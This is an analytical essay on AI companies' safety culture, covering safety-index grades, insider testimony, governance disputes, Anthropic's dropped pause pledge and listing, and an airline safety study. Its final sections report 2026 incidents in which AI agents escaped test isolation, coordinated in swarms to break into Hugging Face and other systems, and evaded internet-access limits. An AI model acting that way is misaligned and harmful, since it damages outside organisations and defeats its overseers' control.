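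The table also lists founding years and scores from a year earlier. Those scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | Founded | Answered the 2026 survey | Score, summer 2025 | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade and score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Yes | 2.64 | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Yes | 2.10 | C+ | C (2.28) |
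| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Yes | 1.76 | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 2004 | Yes | 1.06 | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | 2019 | Yes | 0.62 | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | No | Not graded | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | 2023 | No | 1.23 | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | No | 0.37 | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | 2023 | No | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

No company scored above a C+ in any of these three editions. The best grade in 2026 for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was a D+, and six companies failed.

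The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades for judging a safety culture, because some of them concern who can stop a launch. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy, but the policy alone is misleading, because the company also actively enforces an agreement that forbids a former employee to criticise it.

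The institute campaigns as well as grading companies. It organised the pause letter that Musk signed, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed its own 2025 statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence for now. It doesn't seem to favour its donors, since Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 and his company failed the index. Mistral, which publishes its models for anyone to download and modify, objected that the index didn't suit its way of working, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned buyers that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use.

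The institute acknowledges that it must assume companies' official reports are true, and that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture. This is a serious limitation here because a company could earn most of the marks by publishing a great deal, regardless of how its engineers respond to a puzzling test result.

### What the grades follow

The grades don't settle whether being older helps a company score well. The three companies that failed all date from 2023, and across all nine, older companies tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.53. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in seven. Without the three youngest companies, the correlation becomes −0.54, because Anthropic is the youngest of the remaining six and has the best grade.

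Founders' intentions seem to predict the grades better. The three companies whose founders started out worried about AI hold the top three places. If grades had nothing to do with founders, any three companies named in advance would have a 1 in 84 chance of doing that. But nobody named these three in advance, and Musk had been warning about AI for years before he founded xAI. If he counts as a fourth worried founder, the chance of a result this favourable rises to about 1 in 18. The reasoning is also partly circular, because the index gives credit to companies whose leaders talk publicly about catastrophic risks.

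Company size explains very little of the ranking. Google, Meta and Alibaba are all far larger than Anthropic, and their grades run from C to D−. Regulation doesn't explain the ranking either. Mistral is based in the European Union, which has the strictest AI law of the three regions, and it came last. Anthropic and xAI operate under much the same American rules but ranked six places apart. Laws may still set a minimum standard for what companies do. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and several American companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

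The rankings most closely match whether companies answered the questionnaire. The five that answered are exactly the top five, which would happen by chance one time in 126. xAI had answered previous questionnaires, skipped this one and fell from fourth place to seventh. Answering gives reviewers more to approve of and is itself one of the indicators, but careful companies may also be more willing to answer. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations, and four or five more would not help much.

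### People who left and people who stayed

Employees' testimony ought to be better evidence than documents, which don't show what happens to someone who objects. Jan Leike led a team at OpenAI that worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had publicly promised his team a large share of its computing power, but he said the team had sometimes struggled to get what it needed. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic two weeks later.

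Calvin French-Owen, the engineer who saw OpenAI triple in size, was much kinder to the company in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). He thought everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing, and that more people worked on safety than outsiders assumed. Most of them worked on current problems such as abuse, self-harm and requests for help with biological weapons, and fewer on AI that might seek power.

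These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. French-Owen joined OpenAI in the month Leike left, so the accounts cover different years as well as different parts of the company. Both also suggest that OpenAI gave more attention to its current products than to the future systems Leike worried about.

Some of the most worrying details come from French-Owen's praise of OpenAI. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and researchers tended to avoid problems that seemed boring or already solved. High reliability organisations, by contrast, value maintenance as much as novelty. French-Owen's team built Codex, which writes software, in seven weeks, and on the night before the launch five team members were up until four in the morning. He mentions no safety review of Codex, but there must have been one, because OpenAI published a safety report on it the day it launched. Many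 of the engineers had come from Meta, and he thought that OpenAI resembled Meta in its early years, as Schein would have predicted.

In a public online discussion in 2024, an Anthropic employee tried out the company's procedure for reporting a breach of its safety framework and described each step. The employee had forgotten the name of the internal link but found it with a search, read a two-page policy and reached an outside website that accepts anonymous reports. The employee added that, in practice, people raise concerns in the company's chat channels.

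Reports made through the anonymous website went by default to a co-founder, and anyone who didn't trust him could go to a board member, Daniela Amodei. When an employee discussed this arrangement in public, readers pointed out that she is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The employee thought she would be fair but agreed to suggest adding another director. The exchange is mildly encouraging because an ordinary employee felt free to discuss a weakness openly, though someone that comfortable speaking up is unlikely to need to report anonymously.

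Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, his resignation letter warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises and said he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". The letter doesn't identify any decision that Anthropic got wrong, and it lists work he was proud of there, including deploying defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism.

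Tech Brew also relays a report that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January, after she opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. The stated reason was sexual discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders don't know which account is true, but the answer would be better evidence about OpenAI's culture than any resignation letter.

All these witnesses come from unrepresentative groups. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 100 of them think it is careless. In one year, 30 of these critics leave, along with 90 of the other 900 employees. Half of the departing critics publish something about the company, but only three of the other 90 do, because satisfied people rarely write about a job they have left. The public reads 18 accounts, of which 15 (83%) are critical, although only 10% of the staff were critics. A journalist who interviewed everyone still at the company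 would find that 8% were critical, and that figure would fall every year as critics kept leaving, even if nothing improved.

Financial interests can also distort what insiders say. Until May 2024 OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise it. Current employees of these companies usually own shares whose value depends on their company's reputation, and people who leave may join a rival, as Leike did. Testimony is most useful when it includes facts that other people can check, such as how much computing power a team received, and when it goes against the witness's interest or sympathies. French-Owen's account of the Codex launch and Altman's reply to Leike both deserve more weight for these reasons.

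### Can worry replace accidents?

The optimistic view is that founders who are already afraid don't need an accident to make them take safety seriously. Anthropic and DeepMind had such founders. They talked about the end of the world, which no founder of a new airline did in the 1980s, and they hired safety researchers years before they had customers. Judging by GPT-2 and the first Claude, this fear could lead a company to delay a release, at least when it had little to lose by waiting.

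However, losses change organisations through feedback and outside pressure as well as fear, and founders can bring only the fear to a new company. They can be afraid of superintelligence without knowing which step in today's work is likely to go wrong.

In 2019, safety researchers at OpenAI were training GPT-2 to write text that people preferred, a technique they were developing for the sake of safety. A change to the code reversed a sign, so one overnight training run rewarded the text people disliked most. Because the instructions told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write little else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training had finished. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the mistake frankly and suggests borrowing an idea from Toyota, whose factory workers can pull a cord to stop the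 production line. It is a good sign that the researchers learned from a near miss, but they had left the training running overnight with no way for anyone watching to stop it.

Worry about AI's dangers can also lead a company to hurry. Anthropic argued in 2023 that it had to work with the most advanced models, because some dangers might appear only in them and some safety methods work only on them. It acknowledged that this could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. The argument may be right, but a founder who believes it will feel that falling behind is unsafe. This is a concern because haste was the most consistent difference between the young technology firms that hurt people and those that didn't.

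Anthropic recognised that a research department was not enough, and wrote that it also needed an organisation able to build the latest safety research into real products. It could hire people who had done this in other industries. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* mentions staff who used to work at NASA and in the armed forces, but lists them among the people who handle recruitment, finance and law.

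A company's safety research may not reach its products. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the results of automated tests and a trial with a sample of users looked good. OpenAI had to withdraw the update within days. It admitted that its release process included no test for flattery and did not yet incorporate its research on related problems, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Sharma and his colleagues at Anthropic had published a study of flattery in chatbots, including OpenAI's, 18 months before the update.

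OpenAI, which was nine years old by that time, then promised to block launches over such misgivings even when the numbers looked good.

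## Whether safety commitments hold when they cost money

OpenAI has promised to block a launch if its testers have misgivings, but the promise won't cost it any money until they have misgivings about a model it badly wants to sell. OpenAI may well keep the promise then, but a published promise doesn't show that the company will, since a careless company could have published the same words.

A safety commitment is strong evidence of a safety culture once a company has paid to keep it. Éleuthère du Pont paid for thick stone walls around his gunpowder, whereas OpenAI gave up little by holding back GPT-2. The cost also has to be large relative to the company's resources. Giving up $10 million is a sacrifice for a firm with $20 million in the bank but trivial for one with $100 billion.

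Journalists write about a company that drops a public pledge, but a company that holds back a profitable model because an engineer is worried may tell nobody. The news would help its rivals and alarm its customers. Companies may therefore keep more of their expensive commitments than the public knows about.

### Airlines after a bad year

If a shortage of money makes companies less careful, airlines should have more accidents after unprofitable years. The economist Nancy Rose tested this in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) by checking whether an airline's operating margin in one year predicted its accidents in the next. She studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. (An airline with revenue of $100 million and running costs of $95 million has an operating margin of 5%.) She used the previous year's margin because accidents are expensive and can reduce an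 airline's margin in the year they happen.

Rose assumed that accidents follow a Poisson distribution, with an expected number equal to

departures × e^(a + b × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors included the average length of flights, the airline's experience, and the calendar year, to account for improvements in technology. Her basic estimate of b was −0.97, with a standard error of 0.54. By that estimate, an airline whose margin rose by 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) would have about 7% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

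That estimate is only borderline significant, and good management could explain it by improving both profits and safety. Rose therefore compared each airline with its own average over the years. The estimated effect became larger and more precise, so differences between well-run and badly run airlines can't fully explain it. A change within one airline, such as the arrival of worse managers, could still have hurt both its profits and its safety.

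The effect was strongest among airlines with fewer than 75,000 flights a year. For them, the same rise in margin went with 14% to 19% fewer accidents, while airlines with more than 225,000 flights showed no clear effect. Accidents were too rare to prove that the groups differed, but the difference was clearer for incidents. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, while large airlines reported slightly more incidents when they were more profitable. Incident reports are less reliable than accident records, but if struggling airlines had hidden incidents, the effect would have been harder to find.

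Rose could not tell why the large airlines were different. They may have found it easier to borrow, or the FAA may have watched them more closely. Her group of small airlines included new ones such as Midway and New York Air, so the result is relevant to young companies. Even these new airlines, though, were bigger than the commuter airlines she left out.

The effect is too small for any manager to notice. At the average accident rate, an airline with 50,000 flights a year has an accident about once every six years. By Rose's basic estimate for small airlines, a fall of 7.6 points in the margin would raise that risk by about a fifth, or one extra accident in roughly 30 years if the margin stayed that low. If the airline had cut maintenance to save money, its managers would see the saving in that year's accounts but could work there for a whole career without seeing the extra accident.

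### Can a company have two top priorities?

Some people who run software teams argue that staff can follow only one top priority. If managers tell engineers to ship quickly and also to make the product reliable, the engineers can blame a late release on reliability work and a faulty one on the deadline, so the managers may get neither speed nor reliability. If the managers rank the two goals instead, the lower one loses whenever they conflict, so on this view a company that ranks safety second does no more for it than one that leaves it off the list.

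Founders would then have to choose between putting growth first, which would compromise safety too often, and putting safety first, which might keep the company from ever getting going. Paul O'Neill put safety first when he took over the aluminium company Alcoa in 1987, and by 2000 injuries that caused a lost day of work had fallen by about 90% while the business prospered. But Alcoa was almost a century old and had no trouble finding customers.

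Some organisations do manage both safety and revenue, as American nuclear plants did between 1980 and 2000. Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer, and the typical plant went from producing less than 60% of its maximum output to nearly 90%. However, an unplanned shutdown is both a warning sign and a loss of revenue, so preventing one mostly served both goals. The goals did conflict at Davis-Besse in late 2001, when the regulator wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner negotiated to keep it running until mid-February, and workers then found a hole in the reactor's lid.

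A weaker version of the argument allows a few leaders to have several priorities if they give their staff only one. Leaders can also make safety a condition instead of a goal. Engineers may then launch as fast as they like, provided they have first explained every strange test result. Such a rule doesn't compete with speed for their attention all year, but on launch day it determines whether they can go ahead. It works only while people treat it as a condition. In the 1980s, the Navy's auditors found that staff had begun to treat the submarine rules as goals.

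### OpenAI's board and its computing promise

OpenAI tried to protect its mission from commercial pressure by giving control to the board of a non-profit, whose directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes the pressure that then came from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom owned valuable shares. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back within five days, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss him, left the board.

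Altman's dismissal was a good test of the board's power, but not a clean test of whether OpenAI would pay for safety. The board complained that Altman had not been candid with it, and a law firm that later investigated concluded that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him but could not make anyone work for his successor.

OpenAI later planned to end the non-profit's control of the business, but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and removed the limits on what investors could earn. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the directors, so part of the original protection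 survived, with help from officials who had no financial stake in the company.

OpenAI also changed the description of its mission on its tax returns. In the return for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, it was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Dropping the words about safety and money looks bad, but the shorter wording resembles OpenAI's 2018 charter, so a lawyer may just have been tidying the text.

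In July 2023 OpenAI also promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to a new team on controlling advanced AI, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. By May 2024 both had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power and that it never got close to the promised 20%. Their account is consistent with Leike's complaint when he resigned, but OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute it.

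Even a company that kept such a promise might give its safety team very little. OpenAI's promise covered only the computing it had "secured to date", which meant by July 2023. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing in the first year, triples its capacity every year, and gives its safety team 20 units a year for four years. The team will have received 80 of the 4,000 units, or 2%. Had the company promised 20% of each year's capacity, the team would have received 540 units in the fourth year alone, more than the company's total capacity in the first two years. Anthropic said that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

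### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's announcement of its September 2023 scaling policy said the policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models if our AI scaling outstrips our ability" to follow the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0, announced on 24 February 2026, removed that requirement. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) quotes the company's description of its new plans as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards". As far as outsiders know, Anthropic never had to pause training under the old policy, so it dropped the pledge before learning what a pause would cost.

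Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* also quotes Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, who did not think it made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In 2023, the company had hoped its example would lead others to adopt similar policies and governments to follow. Rivals published frameworks, but Anthropic thought these had not restrained the industry enough, and the US government had turned against regulation.

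The argument is right only if a careful company reduces other companies' risks by more than it adds itself. Suppose four careless companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe next year, and one careful company has a 1% chance. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 8.7%, or 7.8% if the careful company stops. To make the world safer by continuing, the careful company would have to reduce the others' combined risk by more than about 12% through its research and example. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A careful company may also make its rivals hurry, and it would have to offset that added risk too. Anthropic may have judged this correctly, but its conclusion was also the profitable one, so it would be better if someone else checked it.

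Critics answer that a pledge that ends when rivals advance doesn't restrain a company, because rivals nearly always advance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first. He thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on, and that its next promise will be harder to believe. He did thank it for admitting the change in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start.

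A conditional pledge to pause can still restrain a company with a clear lead, and companies may pause without having promised to, as some did after the incidents that began in July 2026. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and its earlier pledge was valuable because it applied even when they were close behind.

Heidy Khlaaf has a different objection. According to AI Now Institute's *ai company anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she thinks Anthropic's policies always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the ordinary errors and misuse of current chatbots. If she is right, even the original pledge left much of the present danger uncovered.

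In the same week, Anthropic kept a different commitment despite a financial threat. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, gave the company until Friday to remove limits on how the armed forces could use its models, or risk losing a $200 million contract and being effectively blacklisted. Anthropic would not allow its models to control weapons or be used for mass surveillance of Americans, and it was still fighting the government over such restrictions that November, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

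The contract was worth about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and a blacklisting could have cost much more. Refusing also won the company admirers, so the net cost is hard to estimate. Still, the refusal is better evidence of principle than anything Anthropic did before it had customers. This commitment may have been easier to keep than the pledge to pause, because the company could roughly estimate the cost of losing a customer but not how far behind a pause would leave it.

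### A trust that nobody has tested

In the days after Altman's dismissal, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company but control a special share that lets them elect and remove most of the board. They can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they could choose directors who would.

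The seven founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the trustees. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a harsher critique, that the Trust is weak and opaque and that at least one director it appointed had no visible interest in existential risk.

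The board's safety committee has two members. Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so he has useful experience from another dangerous industry. The other member, Chris Liddell, is a former White House official. The Trust has made the board less independent in one respect. Because the trustees control most of the seats, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

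Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the trustees would overrule the founders in a dispute about safety. Anthropic's rules called for the board to consult the trustees before changing the scaling policy, and Anthropic still dropped its pledge to pause. The trustees may have agreed with Kaplan, or objected and lost. They also share the weakness of OpenAI's old board, since they can replace directors but can't stop the staff from leaving.

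### The stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier.

*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) counted 42 uses in the company's prospectus of "Company Purpose", which means developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit, and noted that Anthropic gives investors "no assurance" that its efforts to reduce the risks will succeed. The company also warns that, for the public good, it may delay or abandon opportunities, even at shareholders' expense in the short term. In a September draft it called safety work "resource-intensive" but did not say how much it spent. Companies put warnings in a prospectus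 partly to keep investors from suing them later for hiding a danger, so these passages are weak evidence of either honesty or recklessness.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if its models can't help build their successors. Anthropic has also agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, or about $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Most of that is under contracts it can't cancel, so it would owe the money even if it stopped training new models.

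Anthropic could still afford to pause. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the listing. In Rose's terms, it is now closer to a large, profitable airline than to a small, struggling one. But Rose measured the effect of having too little money, while the pressure on Anthropic comes from how much more it could make. It had no sales to lose when it held back the first Claude in 2022. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. If a pause stopped that growth for three months, it would cost the company about $7.6 billion in the next quarter alone.

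The day before the listing, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. Some signatories want AI to advance faster, and others want it to slow down.

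Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the centre had signed, and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI. Max Tegmark also signed, which is consistent with the C+ that the institute he chairs had given Anthropic in July, although that was the best grade of nine companies.

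The central charge is fair, because Anthropic did weaken its pledge and is trying to build what it warns about. The claim that it did so "quietly" is unfair in the case of the February change, which the company announced on its own blog. The charge that it lobbied for self-serving regulation is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, but a company may ask for changes because a bill is badly written or because it is inconvenient. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the statement. It had earlier declined to discuss the prospectus with the Los Angeles Times, citing rules that limit what companies can say around a listing.

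The new shareholders can't vote the founders out, because the founders hold more than half of the votes on general matters. The shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and would shrink its staff's savings. On the other hand, investors in a listed American company can sue over false statements, so Anthropic now has more to lose by exaggerating how careful it is.

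The listing may matter most through its effect on employees. *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа, relays CNN's report that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 staff now each own shares worth more than $1 million. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares from the start of trading. At OpenAI in 2023, staff with valuable shares helped defeat the board, and Anthropic's staff have much more wealth to protect. But an engineer who has sold $1 million of shares can afford to resign over a launch she thinks is dangerous.

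## How AI companies responded to the serious incidents of 2026

The most public test of these commitments began in July 2026. Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into other organisations' computer systems without permission. The companies were testing the agents at the time, in environments that should have isolated them from the outside world. As far as anyone knows, nobody was physically harmed.

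If companies learn only from harm, these four would probably have been careless before July and changed quickly afterwards. Any that already had careful habits would probably have noticed the break-ins themselves, reported them without prompting, and prevented anything similar from happening again.

### Who noticed

Between 11 and 13 July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to get information for a test task. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. It then let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined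 the attack.

Many of the dates in the table come from the list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the others come from the companies' statements and press reports.

| Company | When it happened | When the company noticed | When and why it disclosed | What it stopped | What it restarted | Anything similar since? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July, after Hugging Face had reported an intrusion | Some training in August, most work on its top models in September | Its largest training run, on 28 August. No date known for the rest | Yes, on 20 September |
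| Anthropic | From April | During a review of old test runs | 30 July, after the review | Outside hacking tests and riskier training | The riskier training, after several weeks | A fourth case, disclosed on 9 September |
| Meta | Not known | Not known | By 5 August, reason not known | Delayed a Muse model, citing safety and security | Not known | None known |
| Google | May | Not known | 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry | Nothing known | – | None known |

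Anthropic's staff went back through 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. If each break-in took one run, that is about one run in 47,000. Someone who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had a 2% chance of finding any of them, so spot checks would probably have missed the break-ins. Anthropic needed software to monitor every run or a fully sealed test environment, and evidently it had neither.

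Anthropic volunteered its results nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The timing suggests that OpenAI's accident prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own. If so, this was a quick case of vicarious learning. Google disclosed its incidents about four months after they happened, and only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Either Google had known and kept quiet, or nobody there had looked. Meta blamed a mistake in the set-up of a test run by Irregular, an outside security firm. That may be accurate, but a company can share the blame for a contractor's mistake, as ValuJet did.

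### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's response was large and fairly fast. On 7 August it paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra wherever the work did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in preparing its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra to customers on 3 September.

On 20 September, 23 days after the big run restarted, an agent in another training run got past OpenAI's limits on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models.

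The second incident was much less serious than the first, and this time OpenAI found it without a victim's report. But the August controls were supposed to contain agents, and one escaped within a month. After *Challenger*, NASA repaired a joint but didn't change how managers treated other warning signs. OpenAI may have made a similar mistake, although one small escape is weak evidence for that.

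The number of incidents is also hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of them, including failed attempts, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. A company that monitors its agents more closely will find more incidents, so a rising count in autumn 2026 could mean that the agents were getting worse, the monitoring was improving, or both.

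At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, and OpenAI's researchers had objected to releasing it. OpenAI therefore seems to have kept its 2025 promise to block launches over testers' misgivings, even for a product it wanted to sell.

OpenAI's decision to hold back a model is probably weaker evidence of a strong safety culture than the delayed launch in the invented example for new companies. In that example, the delay raised the chance of a strong safety culture from 20% to 56%, because strong companies were five times as likely as weak ones to have delayed a launch. But even a careless company might hold back a model two months after its agents had attacked somebody, with reporters watching. If 80% of strong companies and 40% of weak ones would do so in that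 position, the estimate rises only from 20% to 33%.

### What each view predicted

Anthropic's response was similar to OpenAI's. In a post on 31 August, it announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later stopped giving its internal tests live internet access, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*.

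Anthropic had also delayed releasing a model before any of this became public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The evidence for Anthropic's motives again comes mainly from Anthropic. Still, if the account is right, the company was being careful about releasing a model during the same months in which its agents were breaking into other people's systems unnoticed.

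| | If careful habits came first | If only harm teaches | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The company catches its own agents | Others do, or nobody does for months | Mostly the second |
| Disclosing | Unprompted | Under pressure | Anthropic volunteered, OpenAI followed its victim, Google followed a journalist |
| Expensive caution before July | Some | None | Anthropic held back Mythos |
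| Change after July | Little needed | A lot | A lot at OpenAI and Anthropic, less visible at Meta and Google |
| Repeats | Rare from the start | Rare after the first harm | One at OpenAI within ten weeks |

Neither prediction was very accurate. The pattern is more like DeepMind's early years, when its founders got Google to promise an ethics board for future AI and the company later got into trouble over the data rules for a hospital app. AI companies had thought hard about what customers might do with a dangerous model, but they seem to have thought less about what the model might do during a test, which is a more ordinary kind of laboratory accident.

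### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson helped write OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its major launches. He resigned after three and a half years, which he said made him one of the company's longest-serving employees. On 3 October *The Atlantic* published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

The safety employee who resigned from OpenAI criticized iterative deployment, saying it "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He said the failures were getting bigger as the systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that no single mistake could cause a disaster. He also wanted them to hire people who had worked in such places.

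OpenAI answered that it keeps its models from becoming "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. It had done both within the previous two months, but the big pauses came after failures, which was Robinson's complaint. GPT-6.1 Astra supports OpenAI's claim better, because OpenAI stopped it after internal tests, before any customer had it.

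Robinson is the kind of witness one should expect to hear from, since unhappy people write more essays. Fortunately his main argument doesn't depend on trusting him. Suppose a company's first release has a chance p of a serious failure, which would do an amount of harm H. Each time, the company learns enough to cut the chance to a fraction r of what it was, while the next model is capable enough to multiply the harm by g. The expected harm from the nth release after the first is then

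p × H × (r × g)^n

If r × g is below 1, expected harm falls with each release. If it is above 1, expected harm rises even though the company is learning. Suppose a company starts with a 30% chance of failure and removes a third of the risk each time (r = 2/3). Its chance of failure falls to 20% and then to about 13%. But if each model can also do three times as much damage as the last (g = 3), expected harm doubles with every release. The company would have to remove more than two thirds of the risk each time for expected harm to fall. Robinson in effect thinks that r × g is now above 1 for OpenAI, but nobody has the figures to check.

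### The case for learning in steps

The best reply to Robinson starts from a point he accepts, that current tests can't guarantee how a model will behave after release. A company that waits for its tests to prove a model safe may therefore wait for ever, or may eventually release a much more powerful model to people who have no experience of the weaker ones. Releasing models in small steps keeps g small in the formula. This was roughly OpenAI's original reasoning. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), OpenAI's leaders decided that putting AI into many people's hands would expose its flaws quickly. They later said that use of GPT-4 had taught them how to improve its behaviour and detect abuse.

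The studies of failure are also on their side, since organisations in several industries learned more from failing than from succeeding.

A second point in OpenAI's favour is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. If OpenAI had released nothing all year, it could still have had that accident, and it might have had more, because it would have spent longer testing. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point in November about models that stay inside the company: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

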